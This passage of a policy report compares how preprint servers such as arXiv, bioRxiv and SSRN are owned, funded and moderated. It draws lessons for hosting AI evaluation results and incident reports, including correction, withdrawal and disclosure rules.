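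Its top grade requires a safe response at least 99.9% of the time, but the other grades depend on a comparison with reference models. A system rates "very good" if it gives less than half as many unsafe responses as the reference, and "good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a system that fails on 2.8% is still "good", which means 336 unsafe responses over 12,000 prompts. A buyer might not expect so many from a system rated "good", so a repository should show the failure rate next to the grade.

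A consortium like MLCommons could host evaluation results well if people from outside the industry had enough votes to stop members from weakening a test. It would be a poor host for incident reports because its members would have to decide whether to publish accounts of one another's failures, knowing that their own could be reported later.

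## Who owns, governs and pays for preprint servers

Preprint servers host research papers that authors post before peer review. Like a nonprofit that hosts AI records, they can't make anyone submit, and they need steady funding for a service that is free to use. They have dealt with these problems since the 1990s. Their owners have included universities, charities, scientific societies and a publishing company. arXiv, the largest preprint server, left its host university in July 2026.

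### From a mailing list to Cornell

arXiv began with an email list. In 1989 Joanne Cohn, a string theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, started sending unpublished papers to colleagues, according to Physics Today (2026). Paul Ginsparg, another physicist, suggested that she automate the list, and she told him to try it himself. He did so in 1991, on a computer under his desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico. When he became a professor at Cornell University in 2001, he took the service with him.

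Cornell's library ran arXiv until 2019, when arXiv moved to the university's computing college and, later that year, to Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York City. Under rules that took effect in July 2023, the dean of Cornell Tech had final responsibility for everything arXiv did and appointed its executive director. Researchers and librarians sat on advisory councils but could not overrule the dean.

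### Why arXiv left

By 2026 arXiv had outgrown this arrangement. Authors submitted about 3,000 papers a month in 2001 and more than 30,000 in March 2026. Ginsparg told Physics Today that running an exchange of that size is not central to a university's mission, which is primarily to serve its own students, staff and alumni. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, added that universities rarely pay what good software engineers can earn elsewhere. arXiv needs such engineers because it is moving three million papers to cloud servers and rewriting its old code.

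Cornell also had less money to spare. Cornell Tech had been covering arXiv's deficits, and Morrisett said it could no longer afford to. The university had begun tightening its budget in 2025 while facing funding cuts and challenges from the Trump administration. That November it agreed to a $60 million settlement to restore its federal research funding.

The third reason concerned donors. In extracts from a Science article that the Open Access Tracking Project (2026) collected, Morrisett said some organisations thought Cornell had too much influence over arXiv and worried that donations to the university might not reach the repository. He told Physics Today that organisations in Europe and Asia were especially likely to have these concerns. arXiv's leaders expected foreign funders to be more comfortable with a separate charity, particularly while US universities were under political pressure.

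Most of this testimony comes from people who ran arXiv and wanted the move, and Morrisett did not name a donor that had refused to give. Later fundraising partly supports his account. arXiv has secured $17.2 million over three to five years from Simons Foundation International, the Siegel Family Endowment and XTX Markets. XTX, a trading firm based in London, fits his description of a foreign donor, but the Simons Foundation had been funding arXiv since 2011, while it was still at Cornell.

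Even independent of Cornell, arXiv remains within the US government's reach. It is an American charity with offices in New York, it depends on a federal tax exemption, and NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have funded work on it. Protecting an AI repository from pressure in one country would require a host, or at least a complete copy, in another.

### A charity with two founding members

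The new host, arXiv, Inc., is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. It has no shares, so nobody can take it over by buying them. Two founding members, Cornell and the Simons Foundation (a New York charity that funds science), set it up and appointed its first board. arXiv also calls the libraries and universities that pay it annual fees "members", but they don't appoint directors.

According to *Board of Directors*, arXiv's account of how its board works, each founding member appoints four directors, and the full board may add up to four more. Directors serve three-year terms and may serve up to four in a row, for a total of 12 years. The founding members will hand over their governing powers to the board by 31 July 2031.

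Three of the eight directors work for Cornell, namely a Cornell Tech finance director, the university librarian and Morrisett. Two work for the Simons Foundation. According to arXiv's announcement, which Price (2026) reproduces, the other three come from the University of Tokyo, an international physics centre and the University of Barcelona. The founding members therefore employ five of the eight directors. They also employ all three officers, including the chair, Ivan Oransky, who advises the Simons Foundation on scientific publishing. He co-founded Retraction Watch, a site that reports on papers journals have withdrawn.

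If the board filled its four spare seats with outsiders, employees of the founding members would hold five of 12 seats and lose their majority. But the present eight directors would choose those outsiders. While the board has only these eight members, each founding member's four appointees can block a decision by voting together, if the board decides by simple majority.

The board appoints the chief executive, who controls the staff and daily operations. Penelope Lewis, formerly chief publishing officer at AIP Publishing, started in the post on 17 August.

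Lewis also receives advice from three councils. The Science Advisory Council represents researchers, and the Institutions Advisory Council represents librarians and publishing specialists. The Editorial Advisory Council, whose chair serves as editor-in-chief, oversees the volunteer moderators who check submissions. arXiv created the science and editorial councils in 2023 by splitting an older scientific board, according to Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Infrastructure spotlight*. When a council can't agree, it passes on both the majority and minority opinions. An AI repository could easily copy this rule, which stops a chair from presenting a divided group as united.

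The councils have little power of their own. The chief executive approves their members and chairs, as the executive director did before. At Cornell, changes to the governance rules needed the agreement of an advisory board that included the councils' chairs. Since July 2026, the chief executive and a committee of senior staff she selects can change the operating guidelines without the councils' consent. She could still consult them, and the board has authority over her. But researchers and librarians have less formal say over these guidelines than they had at Cornell, even though arXiv is more independent of the university.

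### Who could change the mission

arXiv kept its mission when it left, according to Information Today Europe's *After decades of productive partnership with Cornell University* (2026). The mission is to provide an open platform where researchers share and discover new work. Morrisett had to look it up when Jones (2026) asked him for it in an interview, so the written statement is probably not what has kept arXiv free and open for 35 years.

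In *Board of Directors*, arXiv promises that major structural changes and strategic transactions will go through "appropriate review and approval processes", but does not say who could remove a director, rewrite the mission or approve a transfer of the repository. By default, Delaware law lets the members of such a corporation remove directors and lets the board amend the charter without the members' consent. A corporation's own documents can change both rules. To find out who holds these powers at arXiv, a donor would need to see the charter and the corporate bylaws, which are separate from the guidelines for the councils.

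Until 2031, Cornell and the Simons Foundation can at least refuse to reappoint a director who wants to take arXiv in a bad direction. Their powers then pass to the board, whose directors will mostly answer to one another, although state officials can intervene if a charity misuses its assets.

### What arXiv costs and who pays

arXiv's financial year ends in June. The table shows its last full set of results at Cornell for which figures are public, and its budget for the year after.

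| | Year to June 2025 | Share of income | Budget to June 2026 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsored funding**, such as research grants and large gifts for set projects | $3.67M | 57% | $4.64M | 55% |
| **Gifts and member fees** | $1.66M | 26% | $1.61M | 19% |
| **Services from Cornell**, free of charge | $0.82M | 13% | $1.89M | 22% |
| **Other income** | $0.25M | 4% | $0.25M | 3% |
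| **Total income** | $6.41M | | $8.38M | |
| **Spending** | $6.71M | | $8.85M | |
| **Deficit** | $0.30M | | $0.47M | |

In 2025, arXiv relied on Cornell more than its deficit of $297,370 suggests. The university also provided $819,246 in administration, buildings and other support, without which the deficit would have been about $1.1 million, or 17% of spending. Some of that support is a standard overhead charge that a small charity might not face. But arXiv now has to arrange its own accounts, insurance and personnel staff, and it advertised the chief executive's job at $300,000 a year.

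Large grants can make a repository look better funded than it is. In November 2025 arXiv announced $7 million from NASA and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Price (2025) reported in *Repositories* that the NASA money would pay Cornell computer scientists to build and test ways of finding papers, while Schmidt's would pay for software developers to finish the move to the cloud. Neither grant was meant for routine work such as answering authors' questions. In the year to June 2025, arXiv spent about $1.2 million on other sponsor-approved projects. An organisation that hosts AI records should list project grants separately from money it can spend on editing.

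The Simons Foundation's exact share of arXiv's recent income is not public. In 2023 it pledged $5 million over three years, and if arXiv received this in equal yearly payments, it made up about 26% of income in the year to June 2025. The foundation's share was larger in 2013, when it provided $350,000 of arXiv's $770,646 in income, or about 45%. Most of that was a matching grant, so the amount depended on what libraries and universities gave. A matching grant can help a new repository because it gives small donors a reason to pay and shows the main funder whether anyone else values the service.

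arXiv still spreads its financial risk across many libraries and other research institutions. In the year to June 2023, member fees came to $741,846, or 58.5% of all gifts and contributions, according to arXiv's *Annual Report 2023*. Those fees were about 28% of total income, which also includes Cornell's support and research grants. arXiv had 278 members that year, paying an average of about $2,700 each, so no library could have done much damage by threatening to leave.

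Corporate sponsorship of arXiv came to only $20,000 that year, or 1.6% of gifts and contributions and less than 1% of total income. The sponsors in *Our Supporters*, arXiv's list of donors, include Google and Microsoft Research, whose staff also post papers on arXiv. *Funding Support* suggests corporate sponsorships of $10,000 to $200,000 each, in cash or in kind, so the companies that benefit most could give more. But while they give this little, arXiv could lose them all without much trouble.

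Authors added 284,000 papers to arXiv in 2025. Its spending works out to about $24 a paper, or $19 without the sponsors' other projects, although the financial and calendar years only partly overlap. The cost is so low because only about 27 people work at arXiv and volunteers do most of the checking. It had 205 volunteer moderators in 2023. A repository that adds a few thousand incident reports a year would have far fewer records over which to spread its software costs, so its cost per record will probably be much higher even if it is well run.

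### Losing a university's protection

A preprint server that leaves a university may lose its financial guarantor. Cornell, which dates from 1865 and has an endowment of more than $10 billion, covered arXiv's losses for years. A new charity has no parent institution to pay the bills if its grants run out.

Morrisett answers, in a passage that The Living Library quotes, that arXiv needed support that would last "well beyond a particular dean valuing it". He is right that the old protection was weaker than it looked. Cornell's endowment did not belong to arXiv, and the dean who covered arXiv's deficits also had to pay for teaching and research. That dean had announced that he could no longer cover the deficits.

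arXiv has tried to replace that support with longer commitments. Oransky told Physics Today in May that it had raised enough to cover all its expected needs for its first three years, and that the Simons Foundation's support would last for at least five. The $17.2 million announced since then works out at between $3.4 million and $5.7 million a year, depending on how long arXiv takes to spend it. That is between 39% and 65% of the 2026 budget. Morrisett told Jones that arXiv doesn't expect to introduce user fees, advertising or sponsored content.

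arXiv may face difficulty in 2031, when the Simons Foundation's known commitment could end at about the same time as its right to appoint directors. The foundation may well renew its support, but it will have less control over what its money pays for, and Cornell won't be able to appoint directors either. arXiv would be safer if the two dates were a few years apart, and the founders of an AI repository could easily arrange such a gap. arXiv has agreements with two outside preservation services, which should protect existing papers but can't keep arXiv accepting new ones.

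These arrangements are too new to prove that independence works better. Cornell could also have guaranteed its support in another way, such as by contracting to cover a fixed share of costs for ten years. A university that hosts AI records should put its support in writing, because a new dean may not continue an informal commitment.

### How other preprint servers compare

bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, made the same move a year earlier. Both started at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, and moved in 2025 to a new nonprofit called openRxiv. The reasons were similar to arXiv's, according to the Science article. The leaders of the two organisations also know each other, as openRxiv's chief executive, Tracy Teal, helped search for arXiv's.

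openRxiv's main backer is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which committed $16 million when it launched. Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded the initiative with his wife, Priscilla Chan, runs Meta. This is a small concern for a collection of biology papers, but the same grant would create an obvious conflict of interest at an incident database with entries about Meta's chatbots.

A repository with shareholders can be sold without a vote by the academics who supplied its papers. This happened to SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. Its founders set it up as a private company in 1994, and many academics posted papers there without thinking much about who owned it. In 2016 the owners sold it to Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of scientific journals. Within months, a group of social scientists and librarians announced a nonprofit alternative, SocArXiv.

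Ten years after the sale, people can still post and read papers on SSRN for free, though some authors had feared a paywall. Elsevier has connected SSRN to its journals, for example by letting authors who submit to The Lancet post their manuscripts there during review. This is useful to authors, but it also shows why a publisher might pay for a free service. The buyer of an AI repository could similarly keep the records open and use them to sell testing or compliance services.

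Five chemical societies, from the United States, Britain, Germany, China and Japan, jointly own ChemRxiv. Joint ownership makes it harder for one society to sell the server or run it for its own benefit. But the owners also publish journals and have similar commercial concerns, so they are not independent checks on one another. If ChemRxiv began to threaten their journal income, for example, they might all want to limit it.

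The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, owns OSF Preprints and provides the software for servers that other research communities run, including SocArXiv. In 2020 it began charging these communities fees that rose with the number of papers they received. The organisers of INA-Rxiv, a busy Indonesian server, said they couldn't afford the fee of about $25,000 a year, and the server stopped taking papers on the platform. The Center had a fair reason to ask communities to share the costs, but INA-Rxiv's popularity had raised its fee, and its volunteers had no income to cover it. Anyone who runs a small AI repository on another organisation's platform should agree on a limit to future fees before the collection grows.

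| Server | Owner | Board | Main funders | Protection against sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **arXiv** | None; arXiv, Inc. is a nonprofit without shares | Eight directors, half appointed by Cornell and half by the Simons Foundation; up to four more | Foundations, research institutions, grants; formerly Cornell | No shares to buy; who must approve a transfer of the repository is unclear |
| **bioRxiv and medRxiv** | openRxiv, a nonprofit | openRxiv's own directors | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and other donors | A charity has no shareholders to sell it, but it could transfer the servers |
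| **SSRN** | Elsevier, part of the public company RELX | RELX's directors, who answer to shareholders | Elsevier, which also sells services to institutions | None for authors; the owner can sell |
| **ChemRxiv** | Five chemical societies | Representatives of the societies | The societies | Several owners would probably have to agree |
| **OSF Preprints** | Center for Open Science, a nonprofit | The Center's own directors | Grants, donations and fees from community servers | As for openRxiv |

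A charity can transfer a repository to a company if the price is fair and the proceeds go to a charitable purpose. A charity has no shareholders to profit from a sale, but it may still want to sell if it is short of money. A clause requiring an outside body to consent to any transfer would protect the repository better than nonprofit status alone.

### What an AI repository could copy

Evaluation results have the most in common with preprints. A researcher who tests a model usually wants other people to read the result, and can list it on a CV. Many evaluation studies are already on preprint servers, including *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena. The developer may dislike a study, but its named authors are responsible for it, and the host has only posted it. Universities that employ evaluators could pay modest annual fees to an evaluation repository, as they do to arXiv,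 because their staff would use it.

arXiv's legal form would also suit an AI repository: a charity without shares, with founding members whose powers end on a fixed date. The founders could reduce the risk of a takeover by keeping one outside member after that date, perhaps a university or library, whose only power would be to veto a sale or a change of mission. This member would need no money and no role in daily work, so it would have few ways to interfere.

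Copying arXiv's board would be less wise. It makes sense for the Simons Foundation to fund arXiv and appoint half its board, because the foundation gains little from one physicist being right and another wrong. But people with stakes in AI developers fund many AI safety organisations. If such a donor appointed four of eight directors, they could block any decision that needed a majority. An AI repository should give its largest funder at most one seat and keep directors out of decisions on individual records.

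The timing of arXiv's move may be the easiest part for a new AI repository to copy. arXiv spent 25 years at a university that handled its payroll and buildings, and left only after it had about three years of funding. A new repository has no reason to wait 25 years, but it could start inside a university and agree at the outset on the conditions for leaving, such as two years of funding in reserve and at least ten regular funders.

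### Willing authors and unwilling subjects

The comparison is much weaker for incident reports. Authors send papers to arXiv because a dated preprint helps them claim credit for an idea and get comments before a journal responds. An engineer who reports that her employer's model exposed patients' records gets no such credit and may lose her job. We therefore can't use arXiv's growth since 2001 to predict how many reports an AI incident repository with the same board and budget would receive.

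Preprints are also less likely than incident reports to contain accusations. Some criticise a named researcher's work, but most describe a particle, a proof or a piece of software. arXiv spent $344 on outside legal services in the year to June 2023 and nothing in the year to June 2025. Cornell's own lawyers may have done work that these figures leave out, and arXiv budgeted $5,000 for the following year. An incident repository that budgeted so little could be in trouble if a developer made a serious legal threat.

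Scientists can also answer one another on equal terms. Morrisett gave Jones the example of a preprint on a supposed room-temperature superconductor, which other researchers quickly answered with papers on its flaws. arXiv could leave all the papers up without taking sides. A patient harmed by a chatbot's advice can't answer the developer in the same way, because the developer usually holds the logs. An incident host could publish both accounts, but its editors might not find a neutral title.

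A repository of AI incident reports would find it harder than arXiv to attract paying users. arXiv had more than five million monthly users in 2023, many of them at institutions that help fund it because their researchers read it every day. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies might value incident reports enough to contribute, but most would consult them only when buying a system or after something had gone wrong. AI developers would be the closest equivalent to arXiv's member universities, since their engineers could learn the most from the reports, but a repository that relied on developers' fees would lose much of the independence that library funding gives arXiv.

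## Set the rules for admitting, correcting and removing records

An AI repository needs rules that cover a record from submission to removal. It should publish them before its first dispute, because people will suspect that a rule written during a dispute favours one side. Preprint servers have long experience with the people who submit records, but much less with complaints from the companies and people that a record describes. The rules of Every Eval Ever and the AI Incident Database are more useful for handling those complaints.

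### Who may submit

A host can accept records from anyone, or only from people who prove their identity or have an existing contributor vouch for them. arXiv has moved towards vouching. Until January 2026, a newcomer needed only an email address from a reputable institution, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. Under *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's rules for mathematicians, people with an institutional email address who have already co-authored a paper on the site may get an automatic endorsement.

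Endorsement costs arXiv little, but it is hard on people who don't know any established authors. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they disclosed a disability to arXiv and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher had proposed a provisional route in which arXiv staff would review such papers. This is only the researcher's account. In general, arXiv defends endorsement by saying that it keeps papers relevant for much less than peer review would cost, and that people without an endorser can still use their own websites or submit to journals.

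That defence would be weak for an incident repository. A tenant who loses her home after a chatbot gives her bad legal advice is unlikely to know an established contributor, and few people would find her account on a personal website. The AI Incident Database asks people to submit an event if they are unsure whether it qualifies. This brings in more reports but leaves its two editors to sort them. A host that can't do much sorting could ask newcomers for evidence, such as a court filing number or a saved copy of the conversation, instead of an endorser.

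arXiv also limits most authors to two new submissions a month, which slows a flood of papers without anyone having to judge them. An evaluation repository would need a higher limit, because a single tester might examine 50 models in a week.

### Checks before publication

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They check whether a paper is in the right category, meets basic scholarly standards and is likely to interest researchers, but they don't review it as a journal would. SocArXiv, the social science server, tells readers in its *Moderation Policy* that acceptance is not a statement about a paper's quality. An incident repository needs a similar notice on every entry, because readers can easily mistake a listed allegation for a confirmed one.

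Moderation gets harder as submissions increase. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv explained that language models had made these papers quick to produce.

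The rule is easy to apply, but it delays good position papers along with bad ones. A researcher with a new argument about AI testing may now wait months for a conference's decision. An incident repository couldn't copy the rule because no journal reviews incident reports. The nearest equivalent would be to wait for a court or regulator to confirm each event, which would exclude most of them.

arXiv has also become stricter about papers that contain unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of such output. Examples include citations to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, some authors must submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

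This standard of evidence protects honest authors whose prose merely sounds like a machine's, but it will miss a fabricated paper with real references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the difficulty was testing and installing detection tools that soon go out of date. He also said the growing number of suspect papers was putting a major strain on staff and volunteers.

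A made-up incident report would be harder to catch than a made-up paper because it may have no references to check. An editor should therefore confirm at least one fact with a source other than the submitter, for example by asking a court whether it received a filing mentioned in the report.

medRxiv, the medical server, also screens papers for harm. Its screeners look for material that could endanger patients or the public, including research that someone could misuse and papers that could undermine accepted advice on infections, vaccines or treatments. medRxiv may decline to post such a paper and leave it to a journal's reviewers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its sister server bioRxiv stopped accepting papers that predicted treatments from computer models alone.

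Screening for harm can also hold back correct papers. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, which turned out to be wrong. A screener who rigidly followed the official advice could have rejected good evidence against it. An AI repository would face a similar risk if it rejected results because they contradicted a developer's safety claims. Its screeners should ask whether publishing the details would help someone cause harm, and let other researchers judge whether the finding is correct.

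### Refusals and appeals

When arXiv declines a paper, only its authors can appeal. Staff pass the appeal to a different group of moderators, who usually decide within two weeks, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*, arXiv's guide for authors. If the moderators reject the appeal, the authors get no detailed explanation and can't appeal again. The chair of the relevant section committee may check whether the moderators followed the procedure, but is very unlikely to overrule them on content.

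Authors also waive legal claims against arXiv over its decisions to exclude or reclassify their work. Some critics say that researchers hesitate to complain in public because they fear a ban. This is hard to test because people who stay silent leave no evidence. arXiv replies that moderation is not peer review and that its staff and volunteers can't give feedback on submissions. It receives so many submissions that writing even a paragraph on each refusal would take a lot of time.

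An AI repository's editors could give a reason for each refusal in a few seconds by choosing from a fixed list. Atherton and McGregor already provide one for incidents. Their editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system that helped cause it, whether there was harm or near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. A submitter who learns that her report was refused for inadequate evidence knows what to send next. The host could also publish the number of refusals for each reason and each developer, which would show whether reports about one company were refused unusually often.

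Incident repositories need a separate appeal process for the people and companies named in a record, because their interests usually conflict with the submitter's. Someone who did not write the record should hear the appeal.

### Corrections and withdrawals

Preprint servers disagree about how much of a withdrawn paper should remain visible.

| Server | What happens when an author withdraws a paper | What readers can still see |
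|---|---|---|
| **arXiv** | A new version replaces the text with a notice and a public reason | The notice and the full text of earlier versions |
| **bioRxiv and medRxiv** | The paper's permanent link leads to a statement of the reason | The statement and earlier versions, each with a "Withdrawn" watermark |
| **OSF Preprints** | The server removes the text; on moderated services, a moderator must approve | The title, the authors and the reason, if the author gave one |
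| **SSRN** | The author makes the paper inactive | Nothing in SSRN's public library |

arXiv treats every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record, as it explains in *Submission Version Availability*. Its instructions for *Withdrawing an article* also reject some reasons for withdrawal, such as the paper's publication in a journal. Withdrawals are common enough to need clear rules. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and sorted the reasons into ten categories.

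People may still read and cite an old version without noticing the withdrawal. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) describes a partial remedy. Since August 2023, bioRxiv and medRxiv have added "Withdrawn" to the start of the title in the data they send to search engines and indexes, so readers can see it before they open the paper. Withdrawn papers can also stay public. In early 2020, a bioRxiv paper claimed an "uncanny" similarity between the new coronavirus and HIV. Its authors withdrew it within days, but anyone can still read it and see why scientists objected.

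SSRN gives authors the most control. According to *How do I remove my paper from SSRN?*, an inactive paper disappears from the site's public pages and from search engines. This helps authors who posted private data by mistake, but it also lets authors hide embarrassing results. The OSF's compromise, described in *Withdrawing a Preprint*, preserves a trace of the paper, although readers may never learn why the text was removed.

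arXiv's approach suits evaluation results, because other researchers may have used a score before anyone found the error. It could be cruel for an incident report that wrongly accused a named person, since the accusation would remain one click away. The OSF's approach is better for such a report, provided that the host always gives a reason and leaves the person's name out of the notice.

### How Every Eval Ever records a test

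*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, June 2026) describes the most detailed rules yet for a public repository of AI evaluation results. The project combines a standard format for results, software that converts existing results into it, and a shared collection on Hugging Face. When the paper was written, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that had arrived in 31 formats.

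Each record covers one test run. It lists the source of the result, the model tested, how the tester accessed it, and the settings. It includes the scores and instructions for interpreting them, because a score of 0.31 may be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The record can also link to a file with every question and answer.

A field called "evaluator_relationship" shows who ran the test. "First_party" means the model's developer, "third_party" means an independent body, and "self" means the people who contributed the record. These labels let readers separate a developer's own scores from other people's, but they can overlap. A developer's employee who contributes her own test could fit both "first_party" and "self". The labels also don't show who paid for the test. The project's automatic check confirms that a record has the required fields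 and permitted values, but it can't verify that the contributor described the relationship honestly.

Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a stricter standard would have excluded many existing results. The service that ran the model is unknown or missing in 98% of the rows, and on average across the 31 formats, only 23% of rows give the temperature. These gaps are visible, but they often prevent a reader from telling why two scores differ.

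Anyone can propose a record through Hugging Face. The software flags likely duplicates but doesn't reject them, since two runs of the same test may both be worth keeping. A core maintainer then reviews the submission and adds it.

### Records that nobody edits

After a maintainer accepts a record in Every Eval Ever, nobody may change it. If a model's name is misspelled, the contributor adds a corrected record, and the two records link to each other. If a record is based on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a brief reason. In both cases the original record stays available, so a researcher who used it can still reproduce her analysis.

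A test of the system shows what might justify a retraction. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with those published by HELM, a Stanford testing project. In one benchmark, the published answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A zero for blank answers does not measure the model's reasoning, so a retraction would be reasonable. Differences in another benchmark looked like ordinary random variation, which would not justify a retraction.

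The core maintainers have the final say in disputes. They look for consensus on format changes and, if they can't reach it, record the majority's decision and the dissent. For disputed results, they can ask the contributor for more information or add a "disputed" flag, but they won't choose between two runs that both used valid methods.

The rules on corrections and retractions are still a proposal. Batzner and colleagues had faced no disputes over data when they wrote them, so nobody knows how the rules would work against a determined developer. Employees of IBM, Meta and Hugging Face helped write the paper, but its governance rules don't require maintainers to step aside when a dispute concerns their employer. The project should add that requirement and appoint an outsider to hear appeals. It also depends on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy, to keep the old records available.

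Rerunning a disputed test can be cheap. One run of a benchmark with 1,000 short questions costs about $0.96 for a mid-priced model and $1.60 for an expensive one, according to the paper's estimates. Tests of AI agents cost more, with the paper listing totals of $111 to $342 for one system on a benchmark called CocoaBench. A host could choose an independent tester to rerun the test and ask the developer to pay.

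### The AI Incident Database's editorial rules

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to begin an entry with the best public source. They prefer a primary document, such as a court filing, recall notice or company disclosure, as long as an ordinary reader can understand it. Their second choice is a well-sourced independent report, and their third is a specialist or local source with facts that no other source has. A social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. When two sources are equally good, editors choose the earlier one without a paywall.

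A primary document such as a company's statement may be the best evidence of what the company did, but it may also play down the company's responsibility. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise combining official documents with journalism. Editors must preserve the substance of each source when they copy it into the database, so readers can compare the original claim with the editors' summary.

The rules for allegations depend on which part of a story is in doubt. If a company admits that its chatbot sent a message but denies that the message caused any harm, editors state as fact that the chatbot sent it and word the claim of harm cautiously. They also avoid calling a video AI-generated based on detection software alone. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, found that some uncertainty in incident reporting was unavoidable,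 which is why these distinctions matter.

Editors can attach a company's response to an entry. They should correct errors openly and explain any change to the incident's scope. But this explanation is often a brief editor's note, which gives readers much less information than a full version history would.

The guide has no separate procedure for requests from companies named in an entry. An editor can apply the general rules, but a company has no published deadline for an answer and doesn't know who will decide. The database should add a form where the company identifies the sentence it says is wrong and provides evidence for the change. It should also publish the outcome, so that a company can't privately obtain a change that the person harmed would have opposed.

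### Hazardous and confidential records

Some records are too dangerous to publish in full. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The strength of a paper's safety claims would depend on how much of the evidence others can examine.

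| Level | When it applies | What the public receives | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Publication adds no material risk | Questions or suitable substitutes, code, scoring rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| **Controlled** | Publication is risky, but outsiders can review the evidence in confidence | A summary, the reasons for redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined | Strong conclusions with qualifications |
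| **Restricted** | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and an explanation of why the evidence is secret | Background only, not a claim that a model is safe to release |

A repository could use the same levels. If a tester measured how well a model helped people grow a dangerous virus, the public entry could give the model, the tester, the date and a summary of the result. Approved reviewers could see the questions and answers. If they found that most of the questions came from a school textbook, they could move those questions to the public level.

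Secrecy protects authors from criticism, so they have a reason to choose too much of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore let reviewers challenge the level of secrecy an author requests, and would also stop anyone from using restricted evidence to show that a model was below a danger threshold.

Under that rule, restricted evidence in a repository couldn't show that a model had crossed a danger threshold either. If a developer refused to let outsiders review a worrying result, the result would count for less, which might suit the developer. The host could reduce this problem by showing who had refused the review. A developer's refusal should not make readers trust the tester less.

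Different parts of the same incident report need different access levels. The host might make the date and type of harm public, control access to the steps of a cyberattack, and restrict or delete the reporter's name. The proposal covers conference papers, which reviewers assess before publication, but a repository also has to revisit its access decisions after publication, for example when a developer fixes a fault.

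### A demand to delete the lower score

The conflicting MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B are a good test case for these rules. Batzner and colleagues give the scores as 63.7 under HELM's software and 48.8 under another program, lm-eval-harness. Hugging Face traced the conflict to differences in the testing software. The 14.9-point gap is larger than chance alone would usually produce, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and chance would usually move a score near 50% by less than one point in either direction.

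If Meta asked Every Eval Ever to delete the 48.8 because it made the model look worse than it was, the answer would be fairly clear under the rules.

The maintainers would first check whether the record contained a mistake. If it gave the wrong model name, they would add a corrected version. If the software had crashed and returned blank answers, they would mark the score as retracted. Neither happened here, so the 48.8 would stay. The record names the software, which worked as designed, and the paper treats both scores as valid.

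Meta could still submit its own result, which would be labeled "first_party". The maintainers could also add a "disputed" flag with a link to the discussion, as they plan to do in a similar example where an AI agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an old version of the testing software.

If a website built on the data hides every score flagged as disputed, a developer could remove its bad results from view just by objecting to them. A host should therefore require a specific reason for each flag and withdraw the flag if the objection fails.

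Meta would have a better case if it complained about how a website used the score. Ranking LLaMA at 48.8 against competitors tested with HELM would be unfair, even though the score was genuine. The website should compare models tested with the same software, and Meta could reasonably demand that without anyone deleting a record.

### The same demand about an incident report

Suppose a newspaper reports that a housing charity's chatbot told a tenant she couldn't challenge her eviction. She missed the deadline and lost her home. The AI Incident Database creates an entry that names the company behind the chatbot's model, and the company demands that the entry be deleted. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the database's response would depend on the company's reason.

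| The company's reason | Likely result |
|---|---|
| No source shows that the charity used its model | Editors remove the company's name but keep the incident |
| The chatbot gave the advice, but the tenant would have lost her home anyway | Editors state the advice as fact, describe the harm as alleged and can attach the company's statement |
| The newspaper has found that the conversation was forged | Editors revise the entry, and may remove it if nothing else shows that AI was involved |
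| The company has fixed the fault | Editors keep the entry and can record the fix as a response |
| The entry is damaging its business | Nothing changes |

The second reason is the hardest to judge. The tenant may have only a few screenshots, while the company or the charity can choose which parts of the logs to show. The editors should ask for the complete conversation and let the tenant reply before changing anything. If they can't reach her, they should note that in the entry.

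The rules for the two kinds of record should differ most in a case like the forged conversation. Every Eval Ever would keep a score based on false data and label it as retracted. An incident host should remove the text of the entry, because keeping it would repeat a false accusation, even with a warning above it. The host should leave the entry's number, the date of removal and a short reason, such as "source found to be forged". The notice shouldn't name the company, but researchers who had counted the incident would still know to take it out of their totals.

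## Divide the work between hosts and plan for a host's failure

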